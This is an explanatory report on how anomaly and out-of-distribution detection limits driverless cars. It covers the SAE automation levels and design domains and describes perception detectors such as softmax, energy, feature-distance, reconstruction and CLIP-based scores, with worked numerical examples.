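# Anomaly and out-of-distribution detection as a limit on driverless cars

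## The SAE levels and what a car must notice at each

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle. It ranges from cruise control that keeps a gap behind the car ahead to driverless taxis. Modern systems perceive the road largely through machine-learned models. Developers train such a model on many examples, often labelled images, and then measure its accuracy on similar ones. The measured accuracy holds for inputs that resemble those examples, but cars also encounter inputs that do not, such as a sign missing from the training examples, a lorry lying on its side, or fog thicker than anyone planned for.

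An anomaly is an object, event or situation that departs from what is normal on the road, whether or not it is dangerous. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data from which a model learned, so the model's measured accuracy may not apply to it. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. A horse on a motorway is an anomaly even if the model learned from thousands of horses, and an ordinary street at night can be out-of-distribution if the model's developers filmed only by day. A detector is a component that scores how unfamiliar an input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

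When a person drives, or watches a system drive, that person deals with the surprises. A car that drives without supervision must notice them itself or be safe without noticing them. Each kind of surprise may be very rare, but there are so many kinds that a fleet of cars meets them regularly. Engineers call this the long tail. A popular explanation for why driverless cars have not spread faster is that nobody can yet build a car that reliably notices rare and unfamiliar events. Judging that explanation requires knowing which jobs fall to the car and which to a person, and the SAE levels are the usual vocabulary for this.

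### The standard and its terms

SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards for vehicles, first issued the levels in January 2014 in a document known as J3016. Its latest revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), carries the date September 20, 2026 and gives each level a new short descriptor. Paraphrased, except for the words in quotation marks, they run:

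- Level 0: no driving automation.
- Level 1: driver support for steering or speed, under continual supervision by a driver who intervenes when needed.
- Level 2: driver support for steering and speed together, under the same supervision.
- Level 3: the system does the driving within set conditions, and a human must take over after an alert or an obvious fault in the vehicle.
- Level 4: the system again drives within set conditions, but "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk".
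- Level 5: the system drives in any conditions that a human driver could manage, and no human has to take over.

SAE adds that these "are NOT the definitions of the levels of driving automation". The 2026 edition gives its definitions in Sections 4 and 5. This report uses those in the previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021). That edition named the top three levels Conditional, High and Full Driving Automation, from which a buyer could learn very little about who had to do what. The new wording states the human's job up front. The Level 4 phrase about mitigating risk presumably allows for a person who takes the wheel when the motorway ends because they want to get home, although the car could have stopped safely without them.

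Five terms do most of the work in the definitions.

The dynamic driving task (DDT) is the moment-to-moment work of driving. SAE International lists six subtasks: steering, speed control, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn or gestures. Choosing the destination and departure time is not part of the task. SAE groups monitoring and responding together as "object and event detection and response". By this definition, a system that cannot notice things is not performing the whole task.

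An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. SAE reserves the term for Levels 3, 4 and 5.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the maker designed the system: road types, weather, speed, time of day, geography. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle for a single military base, in daylight only, at no more than 25 mph. Every condition has to hold at once. (The abbreviations ODD and OOD are a nuisance, since they look alike, mean different things, and turn up in the same sentences. The text below mostly writes "design domain".)

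Fallback is the response to a failure that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, or to an exit from the design domain. A person who performs the fallback may continue driving by hand. An ADS that performs it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Some risk can remain, since a car stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on qualifies, and so, in some circumstances, does a car stopped in its lane.

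A strange object in the road does not by itself meet either of the two triggers. If a sofa is lying on an ordinary street in fair weather, the car is still inside a design domain defined only by streets and weather, and nothing in the car has broken. Under SAE's scheme, the ADS should handle the sofa as part of normal driving. If it cannot, something has to recognise that before any fallback begins. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams recognises that it cannot drive around a crash scene and asks its user to take over. SAE makes every ADS responsible for monitoring its own performance of the driving task, but leaves open how an ADS should do so when the problem is of a kind its designers never thought of.

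### Who watches, who responds, who falls back

| Level (2021 name) | Who watches for unexpected events | Who responds to them | Who performs the fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver, perhaps with momentary emergency braking | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver; the system detects only some events | Driver; the system controls steering or speed | Driver | Limited |
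| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Driver; the system detects only some events | Driver; the system controls steering and speed | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | ADS | ADS | A user who stays ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, High Driving Automation | ADS | ADS | ADS | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | ADS | ADS | ADS | Unlimited |

The entries describe design intent. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns it. Under the taxonomy, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. Similarly, "ADS" in the second column means that the manufacturer made the ADS alone responsible for watching. This is not evidence that the ADS does the job well. The 2026 edition repeats that J3016 is not a safety standard.

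The main division in the table is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system can steer and brake for hours, and may feel to the person in the seat like a car that drives itself, but SAE describes it as capable of only limited detection and response. This means there are some events it cannot recognise or cannot respond to. The maker can still put it on the road because the driver supervises it and handles those events. If a Level 2 feature momentarily misses something because of an inherent design limitation, SAE does not count that as a system failure.

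People are not very good at the monitoring that SAE Level 2 leaves to the driver. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes an October 2025 crash that killed a family of three on an expressway in Jiangxi Province. A Changan Qiyuan A07 was running in assist mode, the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the car did not detect a semi-trailer that had broken down in the lane ahead. The official investigation named the driver's over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes, consistent with SAE's assignment of monitoring to the driver at Level 2. China has since released one mandatory standard for Level 2 and another for Levels 3 and 4. City News Service reports that makers will bear some of the legal responsibility from Level 3 up, which is also where SAE shifts the monitoring from the driver to the car.

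At Level 3 the person stops watching the road and becomes what SAE calls receptive. The difference is that between patrolling a building for fires and hearing the fire alarm. A receptive user reacts to a request from the ADS, or to a vehicle fault that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to the left. Nobody expects this user to spot a strange object ahead. So if the ADS does not notice the object, no request goes out, and the human backup never comes into play. The ADS also has to notice early. SAE expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks for help, so a warning at the instant of trouble is too late. (How takeovers go in practice is a matter for later, with the records of how often cars ask people for help.)

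At Level 4, the ADS also takes over the fallback from the user. The main change is that, after detecting a problem, it must reach a minimal risk condition with no one to hand over to. It must also monitor the vehicle for mechanical faults, some of which SAE still relies on the person to feel at Level 3. In SAE's example, a faulty brake caliper makes the car pull to the left. A Level 2 driver feels the pull and corrects it, while a Level 4 system has to recognise the deviation, correct for it and limp to a safe stop.

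A Level 4 car may still get remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice or information to the car while it continues to drive itself. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium affiliated with SAE, describes this as an important operational function. SAE defines remote assistance as help given when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. By that definition, it can help only after the car has detected the problem.

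Level 5 removes the design domain. No such system existed at the start of 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a reference page by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. SAE's wording still leaves a boundary, because a Level 5 car only has to cope with conditions that a typically skilled driver can reasonably cope with. It may pull over and wait in a white-out or a flood, but it must first recognise those conditions.

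SAE International calls its level numbers nominal, meaning that they do not rank the levels by difficulty. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much harder to build. Progress for a driverless car therefore mostly means widening the design domain at Level 4 to include more cities, faster roads and worse weather, with Level 5 as the limit.

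### Three ways for an input to be unfamiliar

A car can be in an unfamiliar situation for different reasons. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), computer scientists at the University of York, sort these reasons using a picture of nested regions. Their paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reviews detection methods from the standpoint of safety engineering.

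Let W stand for everything the system could possibly experience in the world. Inside W lies C, the design domain, for which the developers have to provide assurance that the car is safe. They cannot train a model on all of C. They can only collect data from it, and the model they end up with covers a region M that approximates C. Inside M there are also holes, labelled B, where the model makes errors because of its structure or its training. That yields three kinds of unfamiliar input:

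- outside the design domain (in W but not in C);
- inside the design domain but missing from the training data, or nearly so (in C but not in M);
- in the training data but badly learned (in B).

The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the design domain. The model may not learn a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images, and that sign belongs to the part of the design domain that the model does not cover. There may also be a hole in the model, which is a sign that it failed to learn because the developers tuned the training settings for the highest overall score, which made it worse at recognizing that sign.

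The rare sign and the badly learned one are less distinct than they look in the diagram, since both appear in the training images. They differ in the remedy, which is to collect more pictures of the rare sign but to train the model differently for the badly learned one.

A car can often tell that it has left its design domain without a learned detector. A clock is enough for a daylight-only vehicle, and a satellite-positioning receiver is enough for the Chinese sign, because being in China already puts the car outside its domain. Weather is harder, and SAE recognizes that conditions like faded lane markings come and go, so the ADS must judge when a change is serious enough for fallback. Clocks and maps don't help inside the design domain, where the rare sign stands on a street the car is allowed to use. The badly learned sign is probably the hardest for a detector that looks for differences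 from the training data, because the sign was in that data.

Nor does an unfamiliar input have to contain an unfamiliar thing. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the right answers stay the same. Write *x* for the input, such as an image, and *y* for its correct label, such as "pedestrian". Then

$$p_{\text{road}}(x) \neq p_{\text{training}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{road}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{training}}(y \mid x).$$

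The standard example of a shift in inputs is a model that learned from daytime images and then runs at night. The pedestrians it must recognize are the same, but the contrast and brightness of the images have changed. Heavier rain than the designers anticipated has the same effect. Faults in the car can also shift the inputs, such as blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings that vibrate, or a temperature module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. The way developers gather data can also cause a mismatch, because some situations are too dangerous or too expensive to record in large numbers.

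Hodge and colleagues write that at Level 5 the design domain covers the real world, so that C equals W. This is slightly stronger than SAE's definition, which makes exceptions for floods and white-outs, but it correctly describes the trend. As the design domain grows, it takes in inputs that used to lie outside it, and the car can no longer refuse to operate when it meets them.

### What exactly detection might limit

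Somebody who blames poor detection for the slow spread of driverless cars could mean any of three things, from the boldest to the most modest:

1. Without reliable detection of unfamiliar events there can be no driverless operation.
2. Detection limits how wide the design domain can be.
3. Detection limits how strong a safety claim anyone can make for the car.

Airport shuttles can run without drivers and without reliably detecting unfamiliar events, because walls protect their routes from the unexpected. The claim that driverless operation is impossible without such detection is therefore false in general, and is worth discussing only for open roads. Kommersant reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, began offering Level 4 taxi rides on open roads in 2020. This counts against the claim only if Waymo's cars lack reliable detection, and the fact that they operate doesn't show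 whether they have it. They might detect unfamiliar events well, or they might detect them badly and rely on caution, maps, or a design domain where little happens.

If detection is the binding constraint on the width of the design domain, improving it alone would let driverless cars operate more widely. A company that got a much better detector could add snow or a new city to its service without changing anything else. If it could not, because its cars cannot steer on ice or the new city would lose money, the binding constraint is something else. A map of where driverless cars operate cannot show which constraint is binding. SAE International notes that a design domain generally reflects technical capability, but adds in a footnote that it may also reflect business considerations such as revenue potential and risk management.

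The claim about safety arguments is about what a company can demonstrate, which may be less than what is true. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Hodge and colleagues argue that every safety claim holds only within the design domain, so somebody or something must be able to tell when the car has left it. That is not simple in a complex environment and requires monitoring, and out-of-distribution detection is one technique for this. They conclude that more autonomy demands stronger assurance, with such detection as a crucial component.

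The claim about safety arguments rests on reasoning about how safety cases work, with no measurements to support it. A company might respond that its many millions of miles with few crashes already include unfamiliar events, whether or not the cars recognised them as unfamiliar. The claim could also be true even if both of the bolder claims are false. A fleet could run widely and safely for years while its operator remained unable to prove in advance that it would do as well in the next city.

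### Four stages, and a test for incidents

Accounts of crashes tend to put everything down to the car "not seeing" something. That runs together four stages:

- Noticing: the system registers that something is there, or that its input is unlike what it learned.
- Interpreting: it works out what the thing is and what it may do next.
- Responding: it chooses and carries out a suitable action as part of normal driving.
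- Falling back: when it cannot go on, it reaches a minimal risk condition or, at Level 3, hands over to the user.

They correspond roughly to the sense, understand, decide and act model that Hodge and colleagues use for autonomous systems in general, but fallback is treated separately because the SAE levels depend on it. A detector contributes only to the noticing.

In two of SAE's examples of remote assistance, the car detects a problem but needs a person's help with a later stage, so a better detector would not have improved either trip. In the first, a Level 4 car detects an object in its lane that seems too big to drive over, and stops. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The car noticed the object and responded cautiously, but failed to interpret it correctly. In the second, a car comes upon unannounced roadworks and reports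 that it cannot get past, and a person gives it a new path. The car noticed the obstruction but had no way round it.

A car can also respond safely to an anomaly without detecting that it is unusual. For example, a car that brakes for any solid object in its path may stop for a sofa without identifying it as an anomaly. Counting the anomalies a car fails to flag therefore doesn't show how many of them were dangerous.

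In later sections, detection counts as a limit in an incident if a warning that the situation was unfamiliar would have changed the outcome. The warning must come early enough for the rest of the system to use, and everything else, including the brakes, planning software and fallback, must stay the same. If the warning would not have changed the outcome, either the car had already noticed that the situation was unfamiliar, or it had nothing useful to do with the warning.

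The Jiangxi crash is evidence of a missed object and an inattentive driver, but it could easily be mistaken for a failure of out-of-distribution detection. To establish such a failure, an investigator would have to show that the car's view of the trailer was unlike the data its models had learned from, and the published account does not address this. Trailers are common on roads. A warning several seconds ahead might well have made the driver look up and brake, but a warning of an obstacle is different from a warning that the scene is unfamiliar.

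The test also makes detectors look better than they are, because it adds a warning at the one moment when, in hindsight, one was needed, and leaves out the times the same detector would have gone off over a harmless shadow. A car that performs a fallback at every alarm spends much of its day stopped, sometimes in a live lane. A yes in a single incident therefore shows that a warning would have helped there, but not whether anyone could build a detector that gives it without too many false alarms.

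## How anomaly detectors for cars work

How well a detector works depends largely on the source of its novelty score, the number it compares with the threshold. Researchers have tried at least half a dozen sources. Each has blind spots, some of which can be predicted from the score's formula without testing.

Most camera-based detectors build on a semantic segmentation network, which the car needs anyway. This network assigns every pixel to one class from a fixed list, such as road, person or sky. Most researchers use the list of 19 classes from Cityscapes, a public collection of street images. The network has no "none of these" option, so it assigns the pixels of an unlisted object, such as a sofa, to whichever class fits best.

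### Scores from the classifier's own output

Before it picks a class, a network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed treating an input as suspicious when its maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the network assigns to any class, is low. They also warned that this probability is a poor measure of confidence, because the exponential in softmax can turn a small difference between class scores into a large difference in probability. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the maximum probability averaged 91%. The method works because unfamiliar inputs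 tend to score somewhat lower than familiar ones, even when both score high.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the softmax probability with a quantity they call energy, which uses only the denominator:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

(Their general formula has a temperature parameter, here set to 1.) Low energy means familiar.

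Suppose a network outputs logits for car, pedestrian and cyclist. For an ordinary car, the logits are (8, 1, 0). Their exponentials are about 2981, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 2984.7, so the top probability is 2981/2984.7, or 0.999, and the energy is −log 2984.7, or −8.001. For an unclear shape with logits (2.0, 1.9, 1.8), the exponentials add up to 20.12, so the top probability is 7.39/20.12, or 0.37, and the energy is −3.002. Three more invented inputs show where the two scores give different results and where both fail.

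| Input | Logits | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | (8, 1, 0) | 0.999 | −8.001 |
| Unclear shape | (2.0, 1.9, 1.8) | 0.37 | −3.002 |
| Faint, car-like patch | (3, −4, −5) | 0.999 | −3.001 |
| Strong evidence for all three classes | (10.0, 9.9, 9.8) | 0.37 | −11.002 |
| Sofa | (9, 1, 0) | 0.9995 | −9.000 |

Suppose one detector raises an alarm when the top probability is below 0.9, and another when the energy is above −5. Both pass the ordinary car and flag the unclear shape. The faint patch's logits are each 5 lower than the car's. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the patch gets the same top probability as the car, 0.999, and only the energy detector flags it. Liu and colleagues express this as an identity, $\log \max_k p_k = E + f_{\max}$, where $E$ is the energy and $f_{\max}$ is the top logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a high top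 logit and low energy, so adding the two cancels much of the useful difference. In their real example from a network trained on ten kinds of everyday object and animal, a familiar picture and a house number got softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Neither score detects the sofa, which looks more familiar than the car. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because both scores depend only on the logits. If an unknown object produces logits that a car might produce, neither score can distinguish the two.

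Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network becomes arbitrarily confident as inputs move far enough from the training data in almost any direction. They note that the theorem does not directly apply to camera images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. A later remedy, described in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class that comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data. An image of a sofa on a road is not far from the training data in this sense, because most of the image is ordinary street.

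Researchers who work on road scenes have mostly moved on from the plain softmax score. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace the progression from the largest raw logit to logits standardised class by class, and then to networks that propose whole regions and score each one against the known classes. They say such detectors still wrongly flag clouds and trees as anomalies, because these belong to known classes but vary a lot in colour and texture.

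### Distance in feature space

The logits are the last step of a long calculation. In the layers before them, the network describes the input by hundreds of numbers called features, and these may differ between a sofa and a car even when the logits agree. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. They compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary and vary together. For an input with features $\phi(x)$ the score is

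$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

This score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. A score near zero means the input is familiar, and a large negative score means it is far from every class. The covariance matters because it scales each deviation by how much the feature typically varies, whereas straight-line distance treats equal deviations alike. If one feature typically varies by 10 among cars and another, independent feature by 1, a deviation of 5 adds $(5/10)^2 = 0.25$ to the squared distance in the first feature but $(5/1)^2 = 25$ in the second.

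The method fails when the network has discarded the information that makes an object unusual. A network trained only to tell cars from pedestrians can do well by registering that an object is large and boxy and ignoring upholstery. It would then give a sofa features similar to a car's. Lee and colleagues found that features from earlier layers often separated unusual inputs better than those from the final layers, so they combined scores from several layers.

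They also assume that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a more recent score without this assumption, the distance from the input's features to the $k$-th nearest training example. A real class can form several clusters, with buses in one and hatchbacks in another. A nearest-neighbour score can handle such classes, but it requires storing examples to compare against.

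In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) applied the Mahalanobis distance to each pixel of a road scene and rejected pixels whose distance was too large. They measured the distance on the network's output values, one per class, rather than on inner features, so the sofa problem presumably carries over. Tightening the threshold reduced errors but left less of the image labelled. As an example, they require a risk of no more than 15%, where risk is the share of the predicted and true regions that doesn't overlap, and labels for at least half the pixels. They expect a full perception system to face stricter requirements.

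### Reconstruction and prediction error

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. If it has practised only on normal streets, it should rebuild normal streets well and sofas badly. The score is the squared difference between the input and the copy $g(x)$:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - g(x) \rVert^2$$

*Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) reviews several pre-2023 detectors for road scenes. A network by Vojir and colleagues learns to reconstruct road surface well and everything else badly, so an unknown obstacle stands out. Lis and colleagues generate a new street image from the segmentation network's class map. If the segmentation network has labelled a sofa as road, the new image shows bare road where the camera image shows a sofa, and another network looks for such discrepancies. This method works only if the mistake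 makes the two images differ. A lorry of an unusual new design that the segmentation network labels "truck" may look much the same in both.

Plain autoencoders have a more basic problem. Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) note in *AD4AD*, a comparison of detectors on simulated road scenes, that autoencoders often rebuild anomalies with surprisingly little error. This is probably because an anomaly such as a sofa is made up of edges, shadows and smooth surfaces, which the autoencoder has learned to rebuild from ordinary street scenes.

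Prediction error applies the same idea to time. A model forecasts the next frame $\hat{x}_t$ from earlier ones, and the score is $\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2$. When Bogdoll first surveyed the field in 2022, he found no camera method that did this. His own later detector represents normality with a world model, a network that learns how a scene develops. It uses both camera images and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Prediction error is better suited to detecting sudden swerves than unusual objects such as a sofa, which is easy to predict once it has been in view for two seconds. Blowing leaves remain unpredictable, so they keep scoring high even though they are harmless.

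### Training with sample outliers

Unlike the scores described so far, outlier exposure needs examples of anomalies. Developers collect images that belong to no known class and train the network to treat them differently. In the original version, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the network learns to spread its softmax probability evenly over the classes for these images, so a three-class network should assign one third to each class.

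Liu and colleagues train on the energy instead. They add a penalty that pushes familiar inputs below one margin, $m_{\text{in}}$, and outliers above another, $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, E(x_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x_{\text{out}}))^2\big]$$

With margins of −7 and −5, the ordinary car's energy of −8.001 adds nothing to the loss. If the sofa is one of the sample outliers, its energy of −9.000 adds $(-5+9)^2 = 16$, and training will change the network until such images yield higher energy.

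Outlier methods depend on how diverse and relevant the sample outliers are, according to He and colleagues, who fine-tune with outliers made from a public collection of everyday photographs. To avoid choosing real objects, Hein and colleagues trained on noise images, and Du and colleagues, according to Bogdoll, generate outliers by sampling from the sparse outer edge of each class's cluster in feature space. But noise doesn't resemble the objects that fall off lorries, and training on points at the edge of the car cluster mostly teaches the network about things that are nearly cars.

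Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) argue in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that an example no longer counts as unfamiliar once it is in the training set. A detector that trains on pictures of sofas and then flags a sofa has arguably learned sofas as a twentieth class. That is useful, but it is weak evidence that the detector would flag an object nobody had thought to include. Bogdoll leaves outliers out of his own training for a similar reason, to avoid a bias towards the anomalies he already knows.

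### Features from large pretrained vision models

A network trained on a huge general image collection is likely to have features for upholstery, fur and rust. Recent detectors freeze such a network and use its features to describe normal streets. Genilotti and colleagues compared eight methods, most of which use this approach and all of which learn only from normal frames. The field developed around factory inspection and medical images.

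PatchCore, the best known, cuts the normal images into patches and stores a representative set $\mathcal{B}$ of patch features. A new patch $u$ gets as its score the distance to the closest stored patch:

$$s(u) = \min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \lVert \phi(u) - b \rVert$$

PaDiM applies Lee and colleagues' idea to better features, fitting a separate bell-shaped distribution at each position in the image and computing the Mahalanobis distance there. In teacher–student methods, a small network is trained to reproduce the frozen network's features on normal images. The anomaly score is the difference between the two networks' features, which should be larger on anything new. FastFlow estimates how probable the features are. Dinomaly is an autoencoder that reconstructs the frozen network's features instead of the pixels.

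PatchCore doesn't record where in an image each stored patch came from, so a wheel lying in the lane can match a wheel on a parked car and be classed as normal. Genilotti and colleagues found that PatchCore was very good at identifying images that contained an anomaly but poor at locating it, which they attribute to the missing positions. PaDiM does record positions. This clearly suits a factory camera above a conveyor belt better than a car, where the same corner of the image can show tarmac and then a bus ten seconds later. PaDiM still located the anomalies better than PatchCore did.

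Detectors vary widely in speed. On a desktop-class processor, PaDiM with a large feature network took 24 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 330 metres. A small version of Dinomaly took 19 milliseconds.

An image region counts as normal only if it resembles the stored patches, however good the frozen network's features are. If those patches all come from dry summer streets, the first snowfall will look anomalous across the whole road, even if the network learned from thousands of snowy photographs.

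### Vision-language models

CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, places pictures and phrases in a common space, where a photo of a tree lies close to the word "tree". It can therefore provide a separate check on the segmentation network. He and colleagues compare each region with the names of the known classes. For each class $k$, they combine three measures of fit: the segmentation network's confidence, the match between the region's features and the class name, and the match between the whole image and the class name.

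$$S = 1 - \max_k \big( 0.7\, S^{(k)}_{\text{conf}} + 0.2\, S^{(k)}_{\text{text}} + 0.1\, S^{(k)}_{\text{img}} \big)$$

In an invented example, an oddly coloured tree has a confidence of 0.5 but good matches of 0.9 and 0.8 to "vegetation". On confidence alone its anomaly score would be 0.5. The combined score is 1 − (0.35 + 0.18 + 0.08) = 0.39, which makes a false alarm less likely. He and colleagues say they use the language model to suppress false positives, not to name new objects. A sofa that the network calls a car with a confidence of 1 scores lower than the tree, even in the most favourable case for the method, where the sofa doesn't match the word "car" at all. Its score is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The weights favour the classifier so heavily that a confident mistake still goes undetected.

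*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes a method that draws a polygon around the road, looks for gaps in the road surface where something may be standing, and uses CLIP to dismiss gaps that match an ordinary class. The method needs no retraining and no sample outliers. Because it concentrates on the road, it may not detect a ladder coming loose from the roof of the van in front until the ladder falls onto the road.

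Another method, in principle, is to give a camera frame to a model that reads images and writes text, ask "Is anything here odd?", and use the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. Such a model might respond to meaning, which pixel statistics handle badly. But its answer would depend on its own training data, which differs from the data used to train the car's driving software. The model would probably answer "no" for an ordinary street at night, even though that scene is out-of-distribution for driving software trained only on daytime images.

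### From pixels to whole situations

Detectors also differ in how much input they process at once. The most widely used taxonomy of road anomalies, by Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, ranks the anomalies by how hard they are to detect. Bogdoll uses it in his dissertation, and most of the examples below are his.

| Level | Example | What a detector has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Overexposed camera, dead pixels | Raw signal with its expected range |
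| Domain | Fog, an unfamiliar region | Whole image with the training images |
| Object | Lost cargo on the road | Pixels or regions with the known classes |
| Scene | People on a billboard | Objects with their usual places and numbers |
| Scenario | A car ahead brakes suddenly | A sequence of events with usual sequences |

A pixel-level detector can outline an object of an unknown class, though its raw output is often speckled. An object-level detector gives one score per object, which is easier for the planning software to use, but another component must first propose the object, and one trained only on known classes may miss an unfamiliar object such as a sofa. A score for the whole image works well for fog but is nearly useless for debris. A sofa 50 pixels wide and 40 high fills about 0.1% of a Cityscapes image, so it barely changes an average over all pixels. Schmidt and colleagues therefore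 run two branches in parallel, one to detect unknown objects and one to score the whole image.

The billboard poses a different problem from the sofa. The printed people look like people, so the network labels them "person" with high confidence, and all the scores above correctly indicate that their pixels resemble the training data. The people are in an unusual place, so a detector that flags them needs some model of where people normally are and how large they appear there. Known objects in unusual numbers raise the same difficulty. Here Schmidt and colleagues object to the taxonomy itself, because an earlier work lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, yet the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

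One proposal defines a corner case by the data alone, as an input $x$ with correct label $y$ whose probability under the training distribution is close to zero, $P(x, y) \approx 0$. New kinds of object are "semantic" corner cases, and fog or glare produces "covariate" ones. A familiar object in a strange place counts only if the model's output depends on location. This definition works for a perception model, which may label a printed pedestrian just as it labels a real one and still do its job. But the car has to decide whether to brake for a pedestrian on a billboard, and the definition offers little help with that.

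Anomalies of motion need a detector that runs over time. Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, cut 100 hours of European test drives into overlapping six-second windows. They summarised each window by a few quantities such as lane keeping, weather, time to collision and relative change of speed. (Relative, because slowing from 200 to 180 km/h is routine and slowing from 30 to 10 is not: the values are 0.1 and 0.67.) An isolation forest then splits the windows at random, again and again, until each sits alone. Unusual windows come apart from the rest after few splits. If $h(x)$ is the number of splits needed, averaged over many random trees, the score is

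$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar{h}(x)/c(m)}, \qquad c(m) = 2H(m-1) - \frac{2(m-1)}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of windows in each tree and $H(i)$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/i$. With the 256 windows they use, $c$ is about 10.2, so a window that takes 5 splits scores 0.71 and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. Le and colleagues use a newer variant that first passes the data through random neural networks, which helps with oddities that lie in unusual combinations of values. They had no labelled anomalies and checked the results against hand-written rules, such as severe rain on a road that the sensors report as dry. As a warning for a moving car the method has two obvious drawbacks. A six-second window describes what has mostly happened already, and it contains only what the perception software reported, so an object which that software missed leaves no trace unless the car reacts to it.

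Detectors can also compare data from different sensors. If the camera detects people where the lidar finds a flat panel four metres up, the mismatch exposes the billboard. Radar measures relative speed directly using radio waves, so it can show that a car identified as moving is stationary. Little work has been done on comparing sensors. Of the 39 methods in Bogdoll's survey, 24 use only the camera and three combine sensors. Readings can also differ for ordinary reasons, such as rain making lidar returns sparser and noisier. A mattress on the road produces no mismatch if the camera, lidar and radar all detect it, even though it is unusual there.

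Bogdoll applies the same principle to two models that distinguish moving from stationary objects in lidar data, one trained with labels and the other without. Their disagreements revealed a number of failures, mostly in scenes that looked normal.

### Registering obstacles without naming them

A car that brakes for any solid object doesn't need a novelty score. Lidar returns a cloud of points in space, and a dense clump of points above the road surface is an obstacle of some kind. OSIS, a method by Wong and colleagues, finds such obstacles systematically. As Bogdoll describes it, the network learns to group points that belong to the same object, whatever the object is. It matches the points it can to known classes, such as cars. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the remaining points into separate unknown objects. Cen and colleagues later built a successor, using OSIS as the baseline.

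Occupancy methods go further and don't identify objects at all. They divide the space around the car into small cells and estimate whether each one is full. In the classic version, each sensor reading multiplies the odds that a cell is full. If a cell starts at even odds and three independent readings each point to "full" with probability 0.7, the odds become $(0.7/0.3)^3 \approx 12.7$, or a probability of 0.93. The sofa fills its cells just as a car would, and the method needs neither logits nor a novelty threshold to detect it.

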